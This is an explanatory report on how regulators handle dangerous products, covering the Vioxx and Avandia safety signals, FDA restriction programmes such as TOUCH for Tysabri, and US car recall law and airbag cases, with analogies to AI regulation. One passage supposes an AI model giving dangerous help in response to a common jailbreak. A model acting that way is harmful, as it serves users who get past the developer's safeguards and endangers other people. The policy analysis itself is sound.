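APPROVe stopped about two months early, on the advice of its safety board and steering committee. Nobody had set a formal rule in advance for how much harm should end the trial. The FDA did not order Merck to withdraw Vioxx and had not yet examined the data in depth. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a new label, but that other treatments were available and the data raised questions (KFF Health News, *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*). Merck's shares fell 27 per cent on the day of the withdrawal.

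In February 2005 the FDA asked its advisers about Vioxx and two related painkillers, Celebrex and Bextra. They agreed unanimously that all three raised the risk of heart problems, according to *COX inhibitors and breast cancer*, a review of this group of drugs. But a narrow majority favoured allowing Vioxx back on sale. These views are compatible, since a patient with a healthy heart and a history of bleeding ulcers might reasonably accept the risk. The FDA said it would carefully review any proposal from Merck to resume sales, but Vioxx never returned.

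### Why so many cases went unnoticed

Heart attacks and strokes are common among the older people who take arthritis drugs. At the APPROVe rates, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would see a serious clot about once every 16 months, compared with once every two and a half years without the drug. No doctor could detect that difference, and each clot would have other possible explanations, such as age, smoking or high blood pressure. A drug that caused a very rare disease would attract attention after a handful of cases, even if it harmed far fewer people.

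*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a weakness of the systems through which doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of serious reactions go unreported. Better reporting would not have solved the problem for Vioxx, because even a large number of heart attack reports is weak evidence of harm without knowing how many heart attacks the same people would have had anyway. For the same reason, it would be hard to detect that an AI model had made ordinary online fraud slightly more common.

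A small added risk causes many cases when enough people take a drug. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Such an estimate combines how much of the drug people took, how often similar patients have heart attacks without it, and the relative risk from trials. It assumes that the relative risk measured in trial volunteers also applies to ordinary patients, and the result depends heavily on who those patients are. Jüni and colleagues calculated that, at the heart attack rate typical of arthritis trials, Vioxx would cause one extra heart attack for every 556 people treated for a year. Among middle-aged and older people in Tennessee's public insurance programme, whose rate was eight times as high, the same relative risk meant one for every 70.

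The number of deaths is less certain. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on industry influence over medical research, attributes to Graham and colleagues a figure of 40,000 to 60,000 deaths among up to 120,000 events. In APPROVe, ten people died in each group, too few to confirm or rule out an effect on deaths.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues give a much larger worldwide estimate of a potential 1.3 million extra cases. They multiply the rate in APPROVe, 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, by the 80 million people who used Vioxx. But patients in APPROVe took the drug for 2.4 years on average. Doctors also prescribed it for short-term pain, so many of the 80 million must have taken it for only days or weeks, and the true figure was probably well below 1.3 million.

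### Was the risk visible by 2000?

Jüni and colleagues argued that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier. They carried out a cumulative meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials of the drug in people with arthritis or back pain. This method adds trials one at a time, in the order their results became available, and recalculates the combined result after each, which shows what a regulator keeping a running total would have known at any date. Before the VIGOR trial, there had been 16 heart attacks and no sign of a difference in risk. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk on Vioxx was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Later trials barely changed that figure.

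VIGOR supplied 24 of those 52 heart attacks, so the argument about naproxen came up again. In the trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo, the relative risk was 1.04, which is almost no difference, but the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12. Jüni and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between comparators and combined the results. With so few heart attacks, though, their test could have missed a real difference.

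Merck's side relied on this gap. Five of the twelve authors of the APPROVe article worked for the company, and the article cites a pooled analysis of more than 28,000 patients that showed no significant increase in risk against placebo or against painkillers other than naproxen. Trials in Alzheimer's disease, which Jüni and colleagues had left out, showed none either. *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?", 2005), a commentary in the Norwegian Medical Association's journal, cites the Swedish medicines agency in support. The agency judged that the meta-analysis omitted relevant data, and that no controlled data had shown Vioxx to be different from placebo until Merck learned the APPROVe results on 23 September 2004. Merck later rejected another article that dated the risk earlier. In a letter printed in The Irish Times' *'Nothing is more important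 than patient safety'*, the company objected that the article's authors were paid consultants to lawyers suing it and had used unreliable methods.

Jüni and colleagues criticized Merck's pooled analyses for combining heart attacks with strokes and other deaths, which would dilute an effect on heart attacks alone, and for counting events that no independent committee had checked. In trials with such a committee, the relative risk of a heart attack was 3.9.

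Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practice records to study 3,218 Vioxx users who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. When they compared these patients with other Vioxx users, they found an 18 per cent higher risk during current use, which became statistically significant after three years of sales. When they compared each patient's last three months with earlier periods for the same patient, they found an 83 per cent higher risk and a signal after two years, in 2001. The second method may exaggerate the risk, because Vioxx use was growing over time and a patient was therefore more likely to be taking it in the latest period whether or not it did harm. The researchers also knew which drug and which illness to look for. A regulator searching every new drug for every common illness would have found many false signals as well.

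On this evidence, nobody could have proved by the end of 2000 that Vioxx was more dangerous than a placebo. But the evidence did raise a serious question about the drug's safety, and under American law that can be enough to make the manufacturer prove again that its drug is safe. The FDA could have pressed in 2001 for a placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart attacks, but the answer came instead from a trial about polyps.

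### Avandia: a signal that weakened

Avandia (rosiglitazone) lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Early trials recorded somewhat more heart problems with it than with placebo, and in 2000 the European regulator asked for a long study of its effects on the heart, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs. That study, RECORD, was still running in 2007 when Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis of 42 trials with 27,847 patients. Patients on Avandia had 43 per cent higher odds of a heart attack, with a confidence interval from 3 to 98 per cent. Their odds of death from heart disease and related causes were 64 per cent higher, but that result could have been due to chance.

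None of the 42 trials had set out to measure heart attacks, and most were small or short. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a larger set of 54 Avandia trials that went before the FDA in 2010. In 15 of those trials, nobody had a major heart problem or stroke, and in another 21, only one of the groups compared had any. A trial without events provides no information about relative risk, and if all the events are in one group, the ratio depends on how the statistician handles the zero. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* points out that with other methods, the increase in heart attacks that Nissen and Wolski found was no longer statistically significant. In two thirds of the 54 trials, a larger share of the comparison group dropped out early. Investigators may have missed heart attacks among those people, which would have made Avandia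 look worse than it was.

But meta-analyses by the FDA, the Cochrane Collaboration and even the drug's manufacturer supported the finding, according to *Rosiglitazone*, a re-analysis of the trials. These meta-analyses presumably used many of the same trials, so they were not independent. In July 2007 an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that Avandia raised the risk of heart problems, and the label received a boxed warning, the most prominent kind.

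The RECORD trial, whose final results appeared in 2009, followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. Those on Avandia were no more likely than the others to be hospitalised or die because of heart disease or related conditions. For heart attacks alone, *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives a relative risk of 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That interval includes both no effect and the 43 per cent increase reported in 2007, so RECORD weakened the suspicion about heart attacks without disproving it. The trial also confirmed that Avandia raised the risk of heart failure.

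In 2010, American and European regulators reached different decisions about Avandia from the same trials. *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease* reports that the drug left the European market but stayed on sale in the United States under strong restrictions. Each decision depended both on the statistics and on the regulators' judgment of how much doubt about a diabetes drug was tolerable when patients could take others.

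The FDA then asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to re-examine the RECORD data independently. The institute's experts reassessed the recorded events and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. On 25 November 2013 the FDA announced that it was removing most of the restrictions.

### What each error cost

Vioxx was probably withdrawn too late. By the end of 2000, the combined trials already pointed to a risk, but the drug stayed on sale for another 45 months, out of 64 in total. If Americans had used it at a constant rate throughout, about 70 per cent of the harm that Graham and colleagues estimated, or some 60,000 to 100,000 cases, would have come after that date. Sales grew, so the share may have been higher. An earlier withdrawal would also have caused some harm, because some of these patients would have taken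 naproxen or a similar drug instead and suffered bleeding ulcers.

With Avandia, the regulators may have restricted or removed a drug that was no worse for the heart than they already knew. Diabetes patients who did well on it had to change drugs, with some risk of poorer blood sugar control. The harm to them is difficult to measure because no statistic separates them from patients who would have changed anyway. Research also suffered. *Peroxisome proliferator-activated receptor agonists modulate neuropathic pain*, a review of the possible use of Avandia and related drugs against nerve pain, attributes the shortage of human studies partly to the conflicting safety data.

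Regulators can weigh the two errors against each other before they know whether the suspected harm is real. Suspending a drug is worthwhile if the probability that the harm is real, multiplied by its size, exceeds the benefit patients lose by switching to the next best treatment. If good substitutes exist, that loss is small, and even a fairly weak suspicion can justify suspending the drug. This favours the European decision on Avandia, although the suspicion later weakened. The comparison is closer for Vioxx, which did protect the stomach, and it depends on how much worse a heart attack is than a bleeding ulcer. That may be why the FDA's advisers agreed about the danger in 2005 but split almost evenly on whether to allow the drug back.

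Both errors also get worse the longer it takes to get an answer. RECORD's final results came nine years after the European regulator asked for the trial, and the FDA took another four years to lift most of its restrictions on Avandia.

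## How do drug regulators restrict a dangerous drug without withdrawing it?

Regulators can keep a dangerous drug on sale but limit who may prescribe it, who may take it and under what supervision. This suits a drug that helps some patients a great deal and badly harms a few. In the United States, a separate statute covers the strictest limits, and the FDA has used such limits to bring back drugs that had left the market. There is less evidence that the limits protect patients as intended.

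### From a new label to named patients

The mildest measure is to change the label, the official information for doctors and patients. The FDA can list another side effect or put a serious one in a boxed warning. It can also narrow the approved use, for instance to patients for whom other treatments have failed. American doctors may still lawfully prescribe the drug outside its approved use. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* examined 153,385 courses of opioid painkillers that were labelled only for people already used to opioids. More than half of the patients showed no sign of such tolerance in their insurance claims or health records.

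Stricter measures make supply conditional. A regulator can require monitoring, such as regular blood tests. It can let only certified doctors and pharmacies handle the drug, or require every patient to join a registry so that the maker can follow what happens to them. Under the strictest measures, the maker ships the drug only for a named patient whose doctor has shown that the conditions are met. Each step should keep the drug from more unsuitable patients, but it will also delay or deter some suitable ones, especially those who live far from a certified clinic.

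### The American programmes and their legal test

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the drug's maker must design, run and assess, and that the FDA approves. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* (2013), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, counts 199 such programmes approved between 2008 and 2011. Most were mild, with 119 consisting only of a leaflet for patients and another 48 relying mainly on letters and similar messages to doctors.

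Before approving a drug, the FDA decides whether the drug needs a programme. It considers how many people will use the drug and for how long, how serious their illness is, how much the drug is expected to help, how serious and common the possible harms are, and whether the active ingredient is new. Once a drug is on sale, the agency needs new safety information to require a programme, but this can come from a new analysis of old data. A programme is therefore easier to justify than a withdrawal, for which the FDA normally needs new evidence.

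The remaining 32 programmes included "elements to assure safe use", the strict part of the system. The FDA can choose from six:

- Prescribers must have particular training, experience or certification.
- Pharmacies and others who dispense the drug must have special certification.
- Patients may receive the drug only in certain settings, such as hospitals.
- Patients must have proof that they can use it safely, such as a laboratory result.
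- Doctors must monitor each patient.
- Each patient must join a registry.

To impose any of these, the FDA must link the drug to a serious harm, such as death, a hospital stay or a birth defect, and conclude that it would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval. If the drug is already on sale without such elements, the agency must also find that milder measures would not be enough. The elements are therefore a legal alternative to withdrawal. The American restrictions on Avandia took this form.

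Each element must address a specific risk named on the label. It must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug, particularly for people with life-threatening illnesses or poor access to health care, and it should disrupt the health system as little as is practical. The FDA can fine the drug's maker up to $250,000 for each violation, and up to $10 million if violations continue. The maker has to supervise the doctors and pharmacies that are also its customers.

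### Tysabri: suspended in 2005, back in 2006

Tysabri (natalizumab) is an antibody that keeps immune cells out of inflamed tissue. Doctors give it by infusion every four weeks, mainly for multiple sclerosis, and the FDA granted it accelerated approval in November 2004. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation by Jones and Katz from the FDA's neurology division, reports that the trials had by then involved about 4,000 people, and that some 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for a year or more. None had developed PML, a viral brain infection that usually kills or severely disables.

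The first two cases came to light within weeks. Both patients had taken Tysabri together with another multiple sclerosis drug for more than two years in a trial. The third patient had Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and had received eight doses. Two of the three died. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, stopped sales in February 2005, and the FDA halted the trials.

During the sixteen months without sales, Biogen Idec rechecked the trial records for infections that doctors might have missed, and found none. With a complete count, researchers could estimate the risk of PML. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*, a set of regional recommendations for doctors, puts it at 1 in 1,000 patients after an average of 18 monthly doses, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. In *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, published on the day the drug returned,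 the FDA acknowledged that nobody could treat PML or predict who would get it. Nobody knew whether the risk was lower for patients who took Tysabri alone, or higher after long use.

The benefit was clearer, as Tysabri was about twice as effective as the available alternatives at preventing relapses, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. An advisory committee voted unanimously in March 2006 to bring it back, and the FDA agreed that June. FDAnews (2006) reported that the FDA expected further deaths. The agency had decided that some patients had good reason to accept that risk.

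The conditions, known as the TOUCH programme, limited Tysabri to use on its own, generally in patients whom other treatments had not helped or who could not tolerate them. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all had to register. Each patient had a brain scan before starting, so that doctors could later tell PML from worsening multiple sclerosis, and had regular check-ups afterwards. Before every infusion, staff completed a checklist with the patient. If any answer was positive, they could not give the infusion until the prescriber specifically permitted it. If a centre did not return the checklist, Biogen Idec generally sent no more of the drug for that patient.

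The infections continued, and the FDA later reported cases in patients who took Tysabri alone, so avoiding combinations had not removed the danger. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 42 cases by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015. The table combines that paper's overall estimate with the trial figure and with estimates from *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*. This review separates patients by whether their blood contains antibodies to the JC virus, which causes PML but which many people carry without harm.

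| Patients | Estimated PML cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| In the original trials, after 18 doses on average | 1.0 |
| Worldwide, up to June 2015 | 4.0 |
| Without antibodies to the virus | 0.07 |
| With antibodies, no earlier immune-suppressing drugs, over six years | 17 |
| With antibodies and earlier immune-suppressing drugs, over six years | 27 |

The overall risk turned out to be four times the trial estimate, and above the top of its confidence interval. Much of the difference is probably due to time, since patients in the trials had taken the drug for an average of a year and a half and the risk rises after two years. The risk is also hundreds of times higher for patients with antibodies than for those without them, so doctors can now use a blood test to predict much of what nobody could predict in 2006.

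Jones and Katz credit the complete follow-up of patients with revealing two of the risk factors, long treatment and earlier use of immune-suppressing drugs. A registry counts everyone who takes a drug as well as those it harms, whereas doctors' reports about Vioxx did not show how many people took it. *Long-term effects of natalizumab on MRI activity and clinical outcomes* reports that a 2019 analysis of the TOUCH registry also linked longer gaps between doses to a lower risk. Jones and Katz ended their presentation by asking whether the programme really helps. It is harder to tell whether the programme itself prevented infections, because no comparable group of American patients took Tysabri without it.

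### Lotronex and the patients who wanted it back

Lotronex (alosetron) had returned in a similar way four years before Tysabri, after patients campaigned for it. It treats women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom is diarrhoea. The FDA approved it in February 2000, and its maker, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew it that November after reports of severe constipation and of ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply. Some patients had needed surgery and some had died. Many other patients wrote to the FDA asking for the drug back, saying their illness had kept them from working or leaving home.

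In June 2002 the FDA allowed Lotronex back on the market at a lower starting dose, for women with severe symptoms whom conventional treatment had not helped. Doctors had to declare that they were qualified to prescribe it, and patients had to sign an agreement about the risks.

The letters were better evidence of Lotronex's benefit than of its risk. They could not show how often the drug caused harm, and they came mostly from people who had done well on it. A regulator that thinks of irritable bowel syndrome as a nuisance will tolerate almost no deaths from a treatment, and these patients could explain how much worse it was. The narrower approved use reserved the drug for the women with the most to gain.

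### Do the programmes work?

The HHS Office of Inspector General examined makers' latest reports on 49 programmes and the FDA's reviews of them. The FDA had concluded that 7 programmes met all their goals and 21 did not. It had reached no conclusion on the remaining 21, often because the data were missing or poor. Only one of the 19 programmes with elements to assure safe use met all its goals. The law requires the FDA to evaluate these elements for at least one drug every year, but by the end of 2011 it had done so only once, for the acne drug isotretinoin.

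These results are weak evidence that patients came to harm. Programmes usually fell short because patients or prescribers knew too little about the drug's risks, but a patient who cannot recall a warning in a survey may still be taking the drug safely. Prescribing can also be unsafe even when doctors give the right answers, as happened with fast-acting fentanyl, which many patients received when they should not have.

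Fast-acting fentanyl products are lozenges, tablets and sprays of a very strong opioid, which patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. Any dose can fatally suppress breathing in people not used to opioids. From March 2012, prescribers and pharmacists had to complete training and enrol, patients had to sign an agreement, and distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies.

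In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) studied 4,877 pages of FDA documents about this programme. In surveys after the first year, between 86 and 91 per cent of pharmacists, prescribers and patients knew that people without opioid tolerance should not take the products. But in the insurance claims that the makers analysed for their fourth-year report, 51 per cent of patients (12,916 of 25,322) had no sign of tolerance. A year later the share ranged from 35 to 55 per cent, depending on the product. These figures may be somewhat too high because claims miss opioids that patients paid for in cash. The FDA asked the makers to validate their method.

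The makers had a plan for removing doctors who broke the rules, but reported removing none. They looked for violations in call-centre reports and enrolment records, where prescriptions that broke the rules would rarely show up. The FDA had also weakened one of the checks. Doctors originally signed the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After makers and some doctors complained that the rules restricted clinical judgment, the FDA let doctors sign instead that they understood what opioid tolerance meant. The FDA first asked for claims data in August 2015, and did not conclude until December 2017 that the programme was missing its overall goal. An AI developer that had to police its own approved users would have the same reason not to search thoroughly for violations.

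*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) found that the programme for fast-acting fentanyl partly succeeded. The study compared prescribing trends before and after the programme began, using claims from Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. Prescriptions for fast-acting fentanyl fell by 27 per cent at the start, while opioid prescriptions as a whole did not change, which suggests that the programme caused the fall. About a year later, fast-acting fentanyl prescriptions began to rise, and they eventually returned to their old level even though fewer doctors were writing them.

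The improvement in who received the products lasted longer. Before the programme, 30 per cent of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth at the start and kept falling. The makers' figure was higher, at 51 per cent, partly because they looked for signs of tolerance only in the days just before the prescription, while Fleischman and colleagues accepted signs from any of several periods in the previous three months. The main analysis found that the programme had no effect on the share of prescriptions that went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year, which was 72 per cent.

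The fentanyl programme relied on a doctor's signature, whereas under TOUCH a missing checklist could stop the next delivery. In 2019 the FDA moved closer to the TOUCH model when it began requiring prescribers to document each patient's opioid tolerance (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*) and proposed a patient registry. In *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), the HHS Office of Inspector General objected that the revised goals no longer limited the products to "appropriate patients", a change that doctors might take as permission to prescribe them for other kinds of pain. The makers announced in August 2024 that they would end production. Fewer than 150 patients were still taking the products, according to the FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024), compared with 42,164 enrolled in the programme at the end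 of 2016.

### Tightening and dropping restrictions

In 2025 the FDA tightened the restrictions on Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. Two patients who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and the maker, Sarepta, stopped supplying such patients in June. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to halt all shipments. The company refused to stop supplying patients who could still walk, gave way within days, and resumed those shipments about a week later with the FDA's agreement. In November the agency limited the approved use to patients who can walk and added a boxed warning about liver failure. Elevidys is given once and cannot be removed, so the narrower approval protects only people who have not yet had it.

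By the end of 2011 the FDA had dropped 100 of its first 199 programmes, but 92 of those 100 had consisted only of a leaflet. According to RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook for the industry, 74 drugs had active programmes in September 2018.

Clozapine, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. The FDA therefore ran a programme that required doctors to report patients' blood counts and pharmacies to check a patient's status before dispensing the drug. In February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected doctors and pharmacies to take part, and it formally ended the programme that June. It had concluded that the reporting rules made clozapine harder to get and that the warnings on the label were now enough to manage the risk. The FDA still recommends the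 blood tests, but patients no longer need a report on file to get the drug.

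## How do car recalls work, and how do they treat software?

A carmaker in the United States doesn't need government approval before it sells a new car. The maker certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts only afterwards, if something goes wrong. NHTSA therefore has no approval to withdraw and must instead show that the car has a safety defect, in court if the maker disagrees. The FDA is in a much stronger position, because once it has raised serious questions about a drug's safety, the maker has to prove again that the drug is safe. Most AI models also reach users without prior approval, so cars are the closer precedent in this respect.

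### What counts as a safety defect

A safety defect is a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Congress barely defined "defect" in the 1966 vehicle safety law, and two cases against General Motors (GM) in the 1970s settled most of what the word means.

The first case concerned wheels that GM had fitted to pickup trucks. Some had collapsed, and GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with heavy campers. The government argued that a large number of failures amounted to a defect whatever the cause. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually known as "Wheels", the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected both positions. It held that a part is defective if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse the maker could reasonably foresee, such as moderate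 overloading. It excludes gross abuse and ordinary wear, so a tyre that wears out with age is not defective.

GM had weakened its own case. Its lawyer had told officials that everybody knew trucks were sometimes overloaded, and the plate on the trucks listed a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, though the true limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. AI developers also know that users will try to jailbreak their models. Under the Wheels test, a model that gives dangerous help in response to a common jailbreak would probably count as defective, even though the user broke the developer's rules.

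The D.C. Circuit held that a "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial, and is normally far less than a substantial percentage of the parts produced. The number needed depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rate of comparable parts, and how important the part is to safe driving. In sworn statements, 160 owners reported 436 failures among 810,000 wheels, or about one in 1,900, which the court considered clearly significant. The government did not have to explain why the wheels had failed, because a wheel should last as long as the truck. But some of the owners had badly overloaded their trucks, so the court sent the case back for a trial at which GM could try to prove gross abuse.

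The second case shows that when a failure is dangerous enough, the government does not have to wait for someone to be hurt. The pitman arm, a part of the steering, could snap on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs and leave the driver unable to steer. GM had sold 26,424 replacement arms for these cars, about six times as many as for the models just before or just after. Yet nobody had documented any injuries or deaths, although the cars had covered some 24 billion miles and were near the end of their lives. GM's expert said that nearly all the breaks happened at parking speeds. He predicted about 250 more failures, with less than a one per cent chance that anyone would die. GM won at trial but lost on appeal in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as "Pitman Arms". The judges held that three undisputed facts proved an unreasonable risk: GM had sold far more replacements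 than usual, arms had broken while people were driving, and drivers lost control when the arm broke.

Judge Leventhal, who had written the Wheels opinion, dissented in part. He agreed that a systematic failure of a vital part creates a strong presumption of danger, but wanted to let the maker rebut it. He also thought GM's rebuttal was poor. GM relied on 64 confirmed failures, two of which had led to accidents, although sales of replacement parts suggested thousands. It could have asked its dealers and customers about the others, but instead treated the lack of complaints as evidence of safety. An AI developer that cited the absence of reported harm without having looked for any would be open to the same criticism.

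The government can lose a recall case, as it did over GM's X-cars, a line of compact cars from 1980. It claimed that their brakes locked too early and made the cars skid. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeated that more than a trivial number of failures shifts the burden to the maker, but it still found for GM. The D.C. Circuit agreed in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988) that the government had not shown a defect across the whole class of cars. Sound cars also skid, so reports of skidding prove little without a comparison, whereas a wheel that collapses has plainly failed. Doctors had the same difficulty with heart attacks among Vioxx users.

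### From a complaint to an order

A maker that determines its product has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. It must then notify owners and provide a free remedy, usually a repair. Most recalls happen this way, without a government order.

If NHTSA suspects a defect that the maker has not reported, its investigators first assess how common and how serious the problem is in a preliminary evaluation. The agency can open one on little evidence. In November 2026 it opened one on 1.2 million Ford Explorers after eight owner complaints and four company reports about burns from side airbags, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026). If the suspicion persists, the investigators move to an engineering analysis, in which they run tests and send the maker detailed questions. NHTSA can then ask for a recall. If the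 maker refuses, the agency issues an initial decision and publishes its evidence. The maker and the public can respond in writing or at a public meeting. NHTSA then makes a final decision and, if it finds a defect, must order a recall.

A maker can still refuse to comply, and the government then has to sue. The judge hears the evidence afresh, and the government has to show that a safety defect more likely than not exists. This can take years. The investigation in the Wheels case began after consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote to the agency in September 1968. The agency issued its order in November 1970, and in 1975 the case was going back to trial. Since 1974 the agency has been able to order a provisional warning to owners while a case continues, but the maker does not have to pay for repairs until it loses.

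Regulators rarely have to order a recall, because makers usually agree to fix defective parts, as Claims Journal's *US Backs Off Effort to Recall About 50 Million Air Bag Parts* (2024) notes. Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, a law firm's commentary, describes an exception from April 2026 involving replacement airbag inflators, the metal canisters that fill an airbag with gas. Certain inflators marked "DTN60DB", probably imported illegally from China, had exploded in crashes and sprayed drivers with metal. NHTSA's *Final Decision* lists twelve such ruptures, which killed ten people and severely injured two. The agency received the first complaint in June 2023 and opened its engineering analysis in October 2025. It issued an initial decision on 2 April 2026 and a final one on 29 April.

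The marking appears to abbreviate the name of a Chinese company, which replied that the inflators might be counterfeits. NHTSA answered that they were dangerous whoever had made them. It added that every one of these inflators known to have been in a crash had ruptured. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody would have investigated an inflator that worked. The agency also cited Pitman Arms for the rule that the failure of a vital part is an unreasonable risk, but the page it cited is from Leventhal's dissent, which treated this as a presumption the maker could rebut. With ten deaths on record, these weaknesses probably didn't affect the result.

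The order immediately banned anyone from selling the inflators and told their makers and importers to recall them. But NHTSA did not know who the importers were or how many inflators were in use. In August 2026 another inflator killed a driver in Dallas, according to an agency statement in Rambler's *Air bag inflator kills 11th person* (2026). Retrieving the inflators already in cars still depended on owners having their airbags inspected.

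### How many recalled cars get repaired

Even when the maker is known and cooperative, many recalled cars are never repaired. In the Wheels case, the D.C. Circuit cited a 1973 Senate report, which found that 75 per cent of owners responded to recalls when the maker paid. In one case where GM refused to pay, 7.6 per cent did. The free remedy, which Congress made compulsory in 1974, therefore matters a great deal. More recently, the average repair rate for recalled American cars has still been only around two thirds to three quarters. It is much lower for old cars, which have often changed hands and whose owners no longer visit a dealer. Unlike the emergency grounding of an aircraft, a recall does not oblige owners to stop using the vehicle.

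### Late reports, scarce parts and rare failures

The weakness of the five-day deadline is that it starts only when the maker determines that a safety defect exists. GM had known since the early 2000s that the ignition switch in some of its small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving. When it did, the engine cut out and the power steering and airbags stopped working. GM's engineers treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers and for years did not connect it with the airbag failures. In 2006 one of them approved a stronger switch without changing its part number, which later made it hard for colleagues to see why newer cars had fewer problems. NHTSA staff considered opening an investigation in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it both times. GM did not begin its recall until February 2014, and the recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. The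 company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

NHTSA fined GM $35 million for reporting the defect late, the highest penalty available at the time. A year later GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case. A reporting duty for AI developers would need to begin when staff know, or should know, about a defect, rather than when the company makes a formal finding, which it can put off. The duty would also need to cover unannounced repairs, since a developer can change a hosted model under the same name even more easily than GM changed the ignition switch.

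The recall of airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata was the largest in American history. It covered tens of millions of inflators, and for a long time manufacturers could not make enough replacements. The inflators contained a chemical that, after years of heat and humidity, could burn too violently and burst the canister. In 2015 NHTSA took charge of the order in which owners got replacements. Older cars in hot, humid states came first because their inflators were the most likely to explode. Some owners received temporary replacements of the same type, since a new inflator was much safer than an old one. For a group of older Hondas, tests suggested that as many as half the inflators might rupture in a crash, and NHTSA told owners to stop driving the cars until they were repaired. The agency could set these priorities only because it had tested inflators of different ages from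 different climates.

The dispute over ARC Automotive's air bag inflators is about how rare a failure can be and still count as a defect. Between 2009 and 2023, the inflators killed two people and injured at least seven in the United States and Canada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. steps toward forcing recall of 52 million air bag inflators* (2023). That is about one casualty for every 5.8 million of the 52 million inflators that NHTSA wanted to recall, whereas the wheels on GM's trucks had failed about 3,000 times as often.

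This rate makes the inflators look safer than they are, because an inflator can rupture only when the airbag deploys, and most airbags never do. If one in twenty had deployed (an illustrative figure), there would have been about one casualty for every 290,000 deployments. If another one in twenty deployed before the cars were scrapped, a recall could prevent about nine more casualties, but it would take nearly six million replacements to prevent each one.

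NHTSA's theory is that welding debris can block the inflator's gas vent, so that pressure builds until the canister bursts. The agency knew of no ruptures among inflators made after January 2018, when ARC finished installing scopes to look for the debris. This supports the theory, but ruptures are so rare that it could be luck. ARC replied that debris had not caused two of the seven ruptures it discussed, and that the inflators came from several production lines over 18 years (DeMattia, 2023, *Airbag Company Opts Not to Recall 67 Million Inflators*). The company blamed random "one-off" faults, which carmakers had already dealt with by recalling the affected batches (TRT World, *More than 30 million US drivers at risk from dangerous airbag blast*). It also argued that NHTSA could order only carmakers, not parts suppliers, to carry out a recall.

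This argument depends on a distinction Leventhal made in his Pitman Arms dissent. Any production process makes a few bad units, and drivers accept that risk, but a fault that runs through a whole class is a defect. The carmakers argued that their ARC inflators had no such defect because millions of them had never ruptured. That is weak evidence, since if every inflator carried the same small risk, a carmaker with five million of them would still have had a roughly 40 per cent chance of seeing no casualties. According to CBT News, NHTSA replied that only a crash can reveal which inflators will fail, and that this is an unacceptable way to find out.

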